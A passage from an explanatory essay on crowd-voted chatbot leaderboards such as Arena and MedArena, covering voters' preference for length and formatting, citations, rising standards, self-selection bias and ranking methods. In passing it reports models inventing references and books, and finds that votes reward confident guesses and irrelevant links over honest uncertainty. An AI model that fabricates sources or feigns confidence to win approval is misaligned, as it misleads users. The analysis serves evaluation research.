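MedArena is a voting site for clinicians only. Doctors and other licensed staff in the United States prove their status with either their national registration number or an account on Doximity, a professional network. Clinicians elsewhere must also give credentials, but the site does not verify them. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported 1,571 votes from 357 clinicians by November 2025. More than 84 percent of those who stated their qualification were physicians, and 62 percent of the clinicians had at least five years of licensed experience.

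Only about a third of their questions asked for medical knowledge of the kind that exams test. Another third concerned treatment, and about a fifth described a case and asked for a diagnosis or the next step. The rest included requests for help with paperwork, such as appealing an insurer's refusal to pay for a heart drug, and with explaining an illness to a patient. The median vote took 55 seconds, and one in ten took more than five and a half minutes. Wu and colleagues contrast this with the "few seconds" that Arena's voters typically spend, but give no measurements for Arena.

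Some of the comments show experts catching errors in answers that a layperson might well have voted for. One clinician, comparing two answers about a microscope image, noted that both were wrong and that one described brain tissue as liver. Another noticed that a model had cited a reference that did not exist.

Clinicians explained 153 of their votes. About a third of these explanations praised an answer's depth and detail, while about a fifth mentioned accuracy. Clinicians may still care strongly about errors. If both answers are correct, a voter has to choose on other grounds, and people who leave a comment may not be typical. But Wu and colleagues warn that clinicians, too, could prefer a persuasive answer that is wrong.

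MedArena can't settle how far specialists and laypeople differ. Its clinicians are also volunteers, and they cast only four or five votes each on average. The site offered 12 models, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 ranked well below the older GPT-4o. Nobody has shown the same medical answers to a matched group of laypeople. The clinicians do seem to share at least one preference unrelated to medicine, since they were more likely to choose an answer with more words in bold, even after Wu and colleagues controlled for length.

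## What volunteers reward in an answer

Like the clinicians, Arena's much larger crowd prefers bold text. Voters don't give reasons, but many of the released battles include the full text of both answers, so researchers can look for what the winning answers have in common.

### Length and formatting

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) examined why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many people expected from experience. The team suspected presentation was the reason and developed style control to test this.

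For each battle, they measured how far the two answers differed in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. They divided each difference by the total for both answers. For length, the measure is:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gets 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gets 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. The team then rescaled the four measures to make them comparable and added them to the Bradley-Terry formula:

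P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄))

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, each z is one of the style differences, and each g is the coefficient for how much that difference sways voters. As with the basic score, the strengths and coefficients are the values that best fit the recorded votes. Because each model has its own strength, the length coefficient depends on whether a model wins more often when its answer is unusually long compared with its opponent's. The new strengths estimate how the models would do if both answers always had the same length and formatting, and the style-controlled table ranks the models by them.

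| What the calculation adjusts for | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If the rescaling gives each measure a standard deviation of one, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer beats an equally strong model's answer 56 percent of the time. That equals 43 points on Arena's scale, more than the 39 points between first and 22nd place in November 2026. An increase of one standard deviation in lists, headings or bold text adds only 3 to 5 points. Formatting seems to matter more when the calculation ignores length, because longer answers tend to contain more lists and bold text. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of compar:IA's French votes, makes the same point.

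The adjustment moved some models a long way.

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

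After the adjustment for length and formatting, five models that had shared sixth place ranked from fourth to 18th. Claude 3 Opus gained mostly from the formatting adjustment, so its plain layout had apparently lost it more votes than its brevity. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second place to a tie for first.

Volunteers have continued to prefer longer answers. The coefficient for length was still 0.238 in April 2025, and LMArena found the style coefficients fairly stable that summer. Meanwhile, in the battles Caoui analysed, the average answer grew from 563 tokens in mid-2024 to 995 a year later, and the number of bold passages rose from 6 to 18.

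Style control can't separate a preference for length from a preference for the qualities that come with it. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that explains its reasoning step by step, which makes it both longer and better. In such cases the adjustment also removes credit for content. The team hoped to run randomised trials, which could show voters the same content at different lengths.

### Tone and emoji

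By April 2025, newer models seemed more emotional than their predecessors, so LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to tone. The researchers told a Google model to ignore the content of the chatbots' replies and sort them into five tones, from very negative to very positive. They then added these labels and the number of emoji to the calculation.

The coefficients were 0.029 for a very positive tone, 0.015 for a positive one, −0.026 for a neutral one and −0.043 for a negative one. All are small compared with the 0.238 for length. xAI's Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Emoji made almost no difference, with a coefficient of −0.004. Caoui, who recorded only whether an answer had any emoji, found a small advantage for answers that did. The results may differ because voters like a few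 emoji but tire of many.

Without adjustment, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time and negative ones 78 percent of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54 percent of the time. Arena attributes this to users who ask a chatbot to "roast" them.

These win rates probably overstate the effect of tone, because they don't account for which model wrote the answer or how good it was. LMArena's own example of a negative answer lectures the user about a redundant phrase and then gets a children's riddle wrong, giving Sally seven sisters when she has one. A voter could reject that answer just because it is wrong.

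### Citations

Answers based on a web search come with links, which voters can also judge. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed 12,652 votes from the first seven weeks of Arena's web-search ranking. Voters again clearly favoured longer answers (coefficient 0.334), but less so when they were looking up a fact (0.156). They also favoured answers with more citations (0.209).

The researchers then checked whether the cited pages supported the text. They used a language model to split the answers from about 800 conversations into single claims and compare each claim with the page cited for it. Citations that supported their claims had a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had a coefficient of 0.27. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect.

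An irrelevant link was associated with almost as many extra votes as a good one, most likely because few voters open the links, though the study didn't record clicks. Some of the "irrelevant" pages were also close to the subject, and the claims citing them went only slightly beyond what they supported. The results are correlations, as Miroyan and colleagues stress, and an answer with many links may be better in other ways.

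Voters also favoured answers that cited community blogs, social media and technical sites such as Stack Overflow, and were less likely to choose answers that cited Wikipedia. They may have had good reason. When the researchers read the losing answers, they found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question, or too old for a question about current events.

Another experiment in the same study shows voters responding to substance. The researchers entered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in Arena's ordinary text battles both with and without web search, and hid the search version's citations so links could not sway voters. Over 544 battles the two were about even, with 143 wins for the search version, 156 for the other and 245 ties. But on factual questions voters preferred the search version by more than chance would easily explain. Its answers typically had more precise dates,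 names and figures.

### Errors and confident wording

More precise figures can still be wrong, and Arena's records don't show which answers were true. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) avoided this problem by having crowd-sourced annotators, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors did better than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Wu and Aji then asked for separate verdicts on different qualities, including accuracy. This improved the language models' judgments but did not significantly improve the crowd's, and a separate verdict on accuracy won't help people who don't know that a claim is false.

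*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) looked at ordinary conversations instead. Of 50 that the researchers examined, only 12 had answers with factual claims, because most people wanted recommendations or to talk about feelings, politics or morals. Nine of the 12 answers contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong figure or an invented book by a real author. In two cases the user chose the answer with the most mistakes. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that factual errors can affect only a minority of votes, and that voters miss many of them.

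Some voters hardly read the answers, so they can only judge them by how they look. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a four-day voting site at COLM, a conference for language-model researchers, which was also open online. The organisers counted a vote only if the voter had enough time to read both answers, and they dropped all votes from browsers whose votes mostly failed this test. These checks and some further filtering removed nearly a quarter of the votes, leaving 1,291 of 1,685. In a second round, 91 percent of votes passed.

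Caoui's results partly support the common claim that voters fall for confident wording. Voters liked a neutral, descriptive tone best, but tentative wording put them off much more than assertive wording did. A language model labelled each answer as assertive ("You should do X"), tentative ("This might help") or neutral. Compared with neutral answers, tentative ones had a coefficient of −0.215 and assertive ones −0.044. A tentative answer would thus win roughly 45 of 100 decisive votes against an otherwise identical neutral answer.

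This scheme counts "I don't know" as tentative. The study doesn't measure whether the doubt was justified, so the penalty presumably applies to honest uncertainty as well as needless caution. That creates a bad incentive for any company that uses votes to choose between models, because honest answers of "I don't know" will lose some votes to plausible guesses.

### How much is capability and how much is taste

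Caoui mainly wanted to find out how much of a model's appeal comes from its ability. He combined English-language battles with benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to estimate how voters weigh a model's capabilities against the length, layout, readability and tone of its answers.

Capability matters a good deal to voters. Caoui estimates that a model scoring 10 points higher on a 100-point index of benchmarks should win about 58 percent of decisive votes against a rival that writes in the same style. An answer with a table should win about 55 percent against an otherwise similar answer without one. Among models with the same benchmark score, voters liked reasoning models less, which Caoui attributes to the wait for an answer.

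Voters largely agree about capability but differ widely about style. Caoui models each voter's taste for length as a draw from a bell curve with a mean of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 1.10. About a quarter of that curve lies below zero, so on a typical question one voter in four would prefer the shorter answer, though the majority still pushes the ranking towards longer answers.

He then asked what had made the available models more appealing between July 2024 and July 2025. His measure of the average user's benefit rose from 4.60 to 6.35. When he gave the 2025 models the average style of the 2024 ones and kept their capabilities unchanged, it rose only to 5.66. Capability therefore accounts for 1.06 of the 1.75 gained, or 61 percent, and style for the other 39 percent. Capability's share was 71 percent for coding and 56 percent for practical guidance.

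These figures assume the mix of topics that people bring to ChatGPT, so they don't simply reflect the preferences of Arena's coders. But the preferences are still those of Arena's voters, and the paper is a preliminary draft. The split also depends on Caoui's decision to count length as style, though he notes that length is probably partly a measure of completeness. If so, the 39 percent attributed to style is too high.

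### Style as part of usefulness

Critics of voting platforms object that voters reward superficial qualities in an answer. *The RLHF Book* replies that style has value in itself and is "intertwined with what the information is". People buy well-told histories of subjects they could look up elsewhere, and by the same argument a chatbot that is more fun to use is a better product.

Some evidence supports this reply, because voters' preferences vary with the task, which they would not if voters simply liked decoration. In Caoui's study, tables helped most when people wanted information or practical advice, and helped little or even hurt in writing tasks. A table that compares four phones is part of a good answer to someone who is choosing a phone. Complex language helped in mathematics and coding but usually hurt in practical guidance. In *Search Arena*, voters cared less about length when they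 only wanted a fact.

I don't think the reply covers irrelevant citations. A link that doesn't support its claim makes an answer look more reliable than it is without helping the reader, and so does a confident guess. The useful distinction is between presentation that helps people understand an answer and presentation that makes its flaws harder to see, but votes alone can't separate the two.

Adjusting the rankings helps to some extent. A reader who distrusts voters' preference for long answers can use the style-controlled ranking, and Scale's Showdown has built-in controls for length, formatting and loading time, according to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*. But a platform can adjust only for features it measures. LMSYS's first version left out tone, and none of these controls covers flattery or false precision. An adjusted ranking also isn't obviously a better measure of capability,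 and *What Wins a Vote?* treats this as something to test against independent leaderboards. Adjustment doesn't change the votes, so a company that trains on the raw votes also trains on the preference for length.

### Rising standards

Most of these findings concern which of two answers voters prefer. Voters can also click "both are bad" when neither answer is good enough, and they became steadily harsher in that judgment.

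Chen and colleagues showed this with models that could not have changed. They kept dated versions such as gpt-4-0613, which the vendor promises not to alter, and models with published weights. They excluded names like "gemini-pro", which can later point to a newer model. This left 1,260,967 blind votes on 2,231 pairs of models, from May 2023 to August 2024. They compared each pair only with itself over time, so differences in quality between pairs could not produce a trend.

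The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1 percent over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024 alone it rose by 1.91 points a month. In a simpler check, the share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall.

Several things besides pickier voters could explain this. People may have started asking harder questions, companies may have quietly changed how they ran the old models, or a redesign of the site may have led more people to press the button. Sceptics may also have replaced the early enthusiasts. Chen and colleagues tested each of these explanations.

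| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| The same, adjusted for the prompt and conversation | 1.57 |
| Easy English questions with a single turn | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 |
| Models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 |
| Votes within the periods between changes to the site | 1.03 |
| Same voter identifier over time | 1.90 |
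| Same identifier judging the same pair over a month apart | 2.30 |
| Newcomers' first votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The rise remains under every alternative. The rows for the same identifier are the strongest evidence, because a change in the crowd can't explain why returning voters became harsher. The last of these rows is based on only 11,642 votes, so its figure of 2.30 is rough. Newcomers also arrived with higher standards than earlier newcomers, probably because they had already used better chatbots elsewhere. Seeing a single strong model didn't make voters harsher in their next battle.

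Voters' choices between the two models barely changed. In 2024, the stronger model of a pair won 66.5 percent of the decisive votes, and the trend was 0.00 points a month. Given the margin of error, that share could have changed by at most 1.9 points in either direction over the seven and a half months, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share fell in the first months after May 2023, when votes and models were few, but was fairly steady from December 2023 on.

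The paper explains the difference with a simple model. The voter rates the quality of the two answers as q_A and q_B, and has a minimum acceptable quality, r. If both ratings are below r, the voter clicks "both are bad". Otherwise the better answer wins. Suppose the voter rates A at 6 and B at 5. If r is 4, A wins, and if r is 7, the voter rejects both. A is better than B in either case, because r doesn't affect the comparison. A is also still better if voters become more observant and mark both answers down by one point. A voter can compare two answers on the screen without remembering any standard, but must remember one to judge whether an answer is acceptable.

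This doesn't guarantee a stable ranking, since a higher bar also changes which battles end in a decisive vote. The battles that drop out could have been the ones the stronger model usually won, though in 2024 they evidently weren't.

The gaps between models' scores are less reliable than their ranking. When Chen and colleagues rate models, they count "both are bad" as half a win for each side. If 70 percent of votes are decisive and a model wins two-thirds of those against a rival, this method puts it 83 points ahead. If 14 percent of all votes then move from decisive to "both are bad", the lead shrinks to 66 points, even if the model still wins two-thirds of the decisive votes.

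The problem is worse for absolute labels. An answer that a rater accepted in 2023 might well have failed with the same rater in 2024, so a developer who pools "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels from both years mixes two standards. A company that tracked users' satisfaction with an unchanged model would conclude that the model was getting worse. Models across the site improved enough that the average model in August 2024 would have scored 78 percent against the average model from May 2023, but the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4 percent at the start of that period and 20.6 percent at the end.

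The votes can't show whether people raised their standards or looked more closely. The log also ends in August 2024, so standards may have levelled off since. But the drift is easy to correct, because it affects most models alike. Of 18 unchanged models with enough votes, 17 seemed to get worse. When Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly drift from battles between other models and subtracted it, the average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Arena could make the same correction today by keeping a few old models in its battles as a fixed point of comparison.

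## Why millions of votes do not cancel out self-selection

Averaging removes random errors. If a tenth of Arena's voters click without reading, their votes split evenly, so a model that would win 60 percent of careful votes against a rival gets about 59 percent. The better model stays ahead, and more votes make the result steadier. But averaging doesn't remove the bias from self-selection. If people who like long answers are more likely to visit the site, the next million visitors will also tend to like long answers, and their votes will skew the result in the same direction.

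### A small correlation in a large crowd

The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out how large such an error can get. Meng started from a question that had come up at a statistics conference: is it better to trust a 1 percent survey with a 60 percent response rate, or a self-reported dataset that covers 80 percent of the population? The answer depends on this formula:

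error of the average = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

N is the population size and n is the number of people who take part. σ is the standard deviation of the opinion, which measures how much people differ on the question. ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between taking part and holding the opinion. It is zero if people who prefer model X are as likely to vote as people who prefer model Y.

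To derive the formula, let R be 1 for people who vote and 0 for everyone else, let G be each person's opinion, and let f = n/N be the share who vote. The voters' average opinion is the population average of R × G divided by f. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), which gives the formula. The formula holds exactly for any sample, however people came to be in it, as long as the recorded answers are what they really think.

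Suppose that 1 billion people use chatbots, that they split evenly between X and Y, and that 5 million of them vote once each. An even split makes σ equal to 0.5. If ρ is 0.005, the error is 0.005 × √199 × 0.5, or about 0.035, so X gets 53.5 percent of the votes instead of 50. That is a lead of about 25 points on Arena's scale, roughly the gap between first and seventh place in November 2026. The usual margin of error for 5 million votes is 0.04 percentage points, about an eightieth of the real error.

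A correlation of 0.005 sounds negligible. In this example, it means that 535 of every 100,000 people who prefer X cast a vote, compared with 465 of every 100,000 who prefer Y. Meng also gives a formula for how many randomly chosen respondents would be equally informative:

n_eff = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

With f = 0.005 and ρ = 0.005, the result is about 200, so the 5 million volunteers carry about as much information as 200 people picked at random.

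The 0.005 is an assumption. Nobody has measured the correlation for Arena, and it can't be calculated from the votes alone because they include no data on people who didn't vote. Meng could estimate it for a large survey conducted before the 2016 US presidential election by comparing the survey with the result. Donald Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to report their choice, with a correlation of about −0.005. At that level, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1 percent of eligible voters, are about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

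AI models never face an election that would reveal the size of Arena's correlation. It could be ten times smaller than 0.005, which would make the 5 million votes worth about 20,000 random respondents, or ten times larger, which would make them worth two. It also differs from one pair of models to the next, so the same voters can be a good guide to some comparisons but not others. The calculation also assumes one vote per person, but the most active 1 percent of the site's voter identifiers cast 22 percent of the votes, so it overstates what the votes are worth.

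More voters don't necessarily make the result more accurate, but they can make it look more certain. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". If Arena's voters increased tenfold and X's supporters remained as overrepresented as before, X would still get 53.5 percent, but the apparent margin of error would shrink by two-thirds. The correlation rises with turnout in this case, which cancels the benefit of the larger sample.

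### Two groups that disagree

Voting and opinion can be correlated because one group of people visits the platform more than another. Suppose model X beats model Y in 60 percent of battles when group A votes and in 30 percent when group B votes. X's score then depends on the share of votes that comes from each group.

| Share of votes from group A | X's share of wins | X's lead in Arena points |
|---|---|---|
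| 80% | 54% | 28 |
| 67% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 45% | −35 |
| 20% | 36% | −100 |

If group A casts 80 percent of the votes, X leads by 28 points. If 80 percent of the wider population belongs to group B, X should trail by 100 points in that population. The margin of error around the 28-point lead is about 7 points with 10,000 votes and less than 1 with a million. More votes make the estimate of that lead more precise, but they don't move it closer to the result for the wider population.

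This example is deliberately extreme, since members of group A would have to be 16 times as likely to vote as members of group B. But if 5 million of 1 billion people voted, the correlation in Meng's formula would still be only 0.027, and the votes would give an estimate about as accurate as a random sample of seven people.

A platform that knew each voter's group could reweight the votes to match the population, a method called post-stratification. In Arena's released data, however, the language of the prompt is about the only clue to a voter's group.

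Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, grouped votes by prompt language to look for real disagreements. For each pair of models, they drew two different language groups at random, in proportion to their share of the votes, and checked whether the groups preferred opposite models. For the five most disputed pairs, the groups did so 42 to 47 percent of the time, mostly because votes on English prompts favored one model and votes on Chinese, Polish or Russian prompts favored the other. For example, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did much better in other languages than in English against Claude Opus 4 Thinking, the stronger model overall. These five pairs are the most extreme of many, and some of the reversals in languages with few votes will be due to chance.

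In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 decisive Arena votes in 116 languages. They found that about 72 percent of them cancel out, because votes for one model in a pair offset votes for the other. They conclude that the single ranking hides several groups with coherent but conflicting preferences.

The cancelled votes are weak evidence for this. A cancelled share of 72 percent means that the winning model in each pair got about 64 percent of the decisive votes on average. That would also happen if all voters had the same tastes and the models were close in quality. Votes between two equally good models would cancel out completely.

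Moondra and colleagues also found that separate rankings for each language fit the votes in that language far better than the global ranking does. But they tested each ranking on the votes used to build it, and they included groups with as few as 50 votes, although 52 models form 1,326 pairs. A ranking fitted to so few votes will match them well mostly by chance. They also report that a set of five rankings covers over 96 percent of votes, compared with 21 percent for the global ranking. They count a vote as covered if at least one ranking in the set predicts it with enough confidence. The 96 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because any ranking and its exact reverse would together predict every decisive vote.

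Studies of individual voters have a similar problem. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) built a separate ranking for each of 115 active Arena users and compared it with the global ranking. The average correlation was 0.04 when the rankings were calculated with the Bradley-Terry method and 0.43 with Elo. Both methods used the same votes, so much of the apparent disagreement must come from the method. A few dozen votes are also hardly enough to rank dozens of models. Voters do differ, as Caoui's estimates of their preference for length also suggest, but Arena's public data can't show by how much.

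### What one score does to disagreement

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when a reward model learns from people who disagree. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's training data, such as who the rater is, what they wanted and how carefully they read.

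Their main example is a chatbot that helps school students with university applications. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose well-off students are 80 percent of the raters and each lose one unit of benefit when an answer mentions the grant, while low-income students each gain 20. The average student gains 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units. But the answer that mentions the grant loses four comparisons in five, so the reward model scores it about 1.4 lower, and training teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out.

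A perfectly representative sample of these customers would produce the same result. Votes record which answer a person prefers, but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always work out from comparisons alone which answer has the higher average benefit, even with unlimited votes. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) makes the related point that single comparisons from more and more situations reveal each model's average win rate on a leaderboard, but the model with the highest average win rate can differ from the one that is most useful on average.

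Ignoring the strength of people's preferences isn't always a fault. A system that gave more weight to stronger preferences could end up serving the people with the most extreme feelings, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. They also show that the Bradley-Terry method does rank answers by average benefit if raters' opinions scatter around the average in the same way for every answer.

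They proved that, in general, it ranks options by Borda count, an old voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes that raters compare all pairs equally often. Arena comes close to this by giving less weight to pairs it shows more often.

Borda count can put a model first even though most people prefer another. Suppose 60 percent of voters rank three models X, Y, Z, and the other 40 percent rank them Y, Z, X. X gets 60 percent of the votes against each rival, for an average of 60. Y gets 40 percent against X and 100 percent against Z, for an average of 70, so Y comes first. If the platform removed Z, X would come first, so the order of two models can depend on which others are in the table.

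Voters can also gain from misreporting their preferences. If X's supporters voted for Z whenever Z was paired with Y, Y's average would fall to 40 percent and X would win. Arena makes this harder by hiding the models' names.

The same effect occurs in real training data. Raters chose the more helpful of two answers in one part of a dataset that Anthropic released, and the less harmful one in the other part. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

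| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters on which answer was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The raters had followed two different instructions, but the combined model had no record of which one each choice reflected, so it blended them. To address this, the researchers trained models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. When one of these models ranked answers by the low end of their range, it preferred the harmful answer only 13.4 percent of the time and still agreed with raters on helpfulness 66.2 percent of the time. A wide range also signals that raters disagree about an answer, which a single score does not show.

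A leaderboard hides it too. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes two imaginary publics that judge six models, a to f. In one, 60 percent of people rank the models from a to f and 40 percent rank them in the opposite order. The other has ten equal groups with mixed opinions, but everyone's favourite is a, b or c, and f is everyone's fourth choice. Every pair of models gets the same result in both publics, so Bradley-Terry ranks the models from a to f both times.

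Suppose people try the top three models and keep the one they like best. Everyone in the public with mixed opinions finds their favourite, but 40 percent of the divided public find only the three models they like least. If each person votes only once, a platform can't tell the two publics apart however many people vote, because the results for each pair of models are identical. It would have to ask the same people for several comparisons.

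Haghtalab and colleagues propose a ranking method that does this. It aims for local stability, which means that no more than 1/k of users should prefer the same outside model to all of the top k models. In the divided public, the top three fail this test because 40 percent of people, more than a third, prefer f to a, b and c. In simulations based on Arena's data, the standard ranking sometimes failed it as well.

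One score per model also seems too simple for Arena's actual votes. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that the one-score assumption fails for models that resemble each other. Differences between voters could explain this, but Arena's data can't separate them from the effect of seeing two similar answers side by side.

### Lotteries instead of rankings

Khalaf and colleagues wanted to identify the best models without forcing voters' disagreements into a single ranking. They began with maximal lotteries, an idea from voting theory. A maximal lottery assigns each model a probability, so that a model drawn using those probabilities wins, on average, at least half the time against any given model. If one model beats all the others, it gets a probability of 100 percent. If X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, all by the same margin, each gets a third. Bradley-Terry would give these three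 models equal scores, as if voters had no preference between them.

However, maximal lotteries are very sensitive to who votes. In one of the paper's examples, English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, each time by 80 to 20. Spanish speakers agree, except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, also by 80 to 20. If English speakers cast 51 percent of the votes, model 1 narrowly beats model 3 and the lottery gives it a probability of 100 percent. If they cast 49 percent, model 1 narrowly loses to model 3 and the lottery gives each of the two models about 49.5 percent.

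Khalaf and colleagues therefore proposed robust lotteries in February 2026. The probabilities in a robust lottery are those that give the best result under the least favourable mix of groups, within limits that the analyst sets. They divided Arena's votes by prompt language and compared this method with the ordinary maximal lottery. The ordinary lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one spread it over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.

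On votes the researchers held back for testing, the robust lottery won more often than the ordinary one in the language groups where the ordinary one did worst, and slightly less often in those where the ordinary one did best. Its results were also more stable. The ordinary lottery's win rate was about 6 percentage points lower on the held-back votes than on the votes used to build it, while the most cautious robust lottery's was about 2 points lower.

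A robust lottery can protect only groups identified in the data. It could guard against too many English prompts, but not against too many programmers unless Arena recorded occupations. It also can't represent people who never visit the site, because it has no votes from them to weight more heavily.

### Careless votes and close races

Careless votes do less systematic damage than self-selection, but they can still change the ranks of models that have few votes. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) took about 55,000 Arena votes and replaced a tenth of them with random ones. Of the three models they followed, one rose five places, one fell five and one did not move. Together the three appeared in fewer than a tenth of the battles, so chance could easily change their ranks. The 10 percent was an assumption, because nobody knows how many of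 Arena's voters are careless.

Such votes are hard to filter out because they look much like honest disagreement. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear guidelines and as much time as they wanted, but they agreed very little.

Near the top of the table, a handful of votes can decide the order. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the most influential votes and found that removing two of 57,477 changed which model ranked first on Arena. The two leading models were versions of GPT-4 with almost equal scores. In both removed votes, the second-placed version had lost to a model ranked below 40th. These votes had a large effect because a surprising result moves a model's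 score more than an expected one. Losing a battle it had a 95 percent chance of winning lowers a model's score almost twice as much as losing an even contest.

The two votes were found by a worst-case search, and removing two at random would almost certainly have changed nothing. The weakness is not limited to volunteer votes, since removing 17 of nearly 110,000 professional basketball games was enough to change the top team. The most robust ranking in the study came from experts who judged answers to a fixed set of questions. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, but that test had only six models, so there were fewer close rivals.

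When the leaders are this close, even a weak link between people's tastes and their decision to vote can determine which model comes first. The link in the worked example above made a difference of 25 points, far more than removing two votes can make.

### When self-selection is harmless

Self-selection does not distort a comparison if whether people vote is unrelated to which model they prefer. It also cannot change the winner if all groups prefer the same model. If model X beats model Y with 70 percent of the votes in group A and 55 percent in group B, X wins whatever the mix of groups, although its lead can range from 35 to 147 rating points. Khalaf and colleagues prove a similar result for a whole leaderboard. If no group prefers another model to X, X is a best choice for every mix of those groups.

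In some of Arena's results, the order of the models appears to stay the same when the voters change. Both the crowd and the graduate students in Chiang and colleagues' test preferred GPT-4-Turbo to much weaker models, and the rising standards that Chen and colleagues measured in 2024 did not change how often the stronger model of a pair won.

Groups of voters are most likely to agree when one model is clearly better, and few people need a ranking in that case. The leading models are closely matched, so a modest difference between groups can reverse their order. Arena could test a model's lead by calculating it separately for each language, for new and returning visitors, and for any occupations users are willing to state. If the model stayed ahead in every group, its lead would not depend on how many people from each group had voted.

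## How votes and rankings reach AI companies

Votes can change a chatbot only if its developer acts on them. Arena has published a good deal about what it gives AI companies, but outsiders know much less about what the companies do with it.

### Tests before release

In a March 2024 policy, LMSYS (2024) set out how it tests unreleased models under codenames. A model stays in battles until its score is stable or the company withdraws it. LMSYS then privately gives the company the score and a sample of up to 20 percent of the votes, and removes the model from the site. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the current version of the rules, keeps these steps and requires at least 1,000 votes for a stable score.

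Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image was called "Nano-Banana" during its tests, according to LMArena. Arena tells visitors that their voice can "directly influence which models move forward".

The tests are therefore well documented, but the claim that a particular company shipped the version that won the most votes is usually an inference, because a company can also weigh cost, safety and its own benchmarks.

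### Purchased evaluations

Companies can also pay for feedback. In September 2025, LMArena launched AI Evaluations. Customers get an analysis of how voters responded to their model, a representative sample of the feedback to check it against, and a guaranteed delivery time. The price depends on how many battles, votes and prompts a customer uses, according to Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*.

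Arena's announcement and its revenue are good evidence that companies buy this feedback. Felicis, which has invested in Arena, says the customers include the world's leading model developers. Arena named no customers in the announcement, so outsiders can only guess which models changed because of a purchase, and how.

### Training on battles

Anyone can train a reward model or a chatbot on the battles Arena has released, including one set of about 100,000. Arena has used reward models based on millions of votes to rank AI models since July 2026, under the name AutoEvals, according to its *Product Changelog*.

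Arena says it shares conversations from pre-release tests so that companies can improve their models. It is less certain that the large companies train on them. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critique of Arena, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) consider it likely because so much depends on a high rank, but they offer no direct evidence from inside a company. They add that a developer can benefit without training on the data. It could use Arena's mix of topics to decide how much code or mathematics to include in training, or have a model write new examples that resemble Arena's prompts.

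### Arena-Hard and other automatic judges

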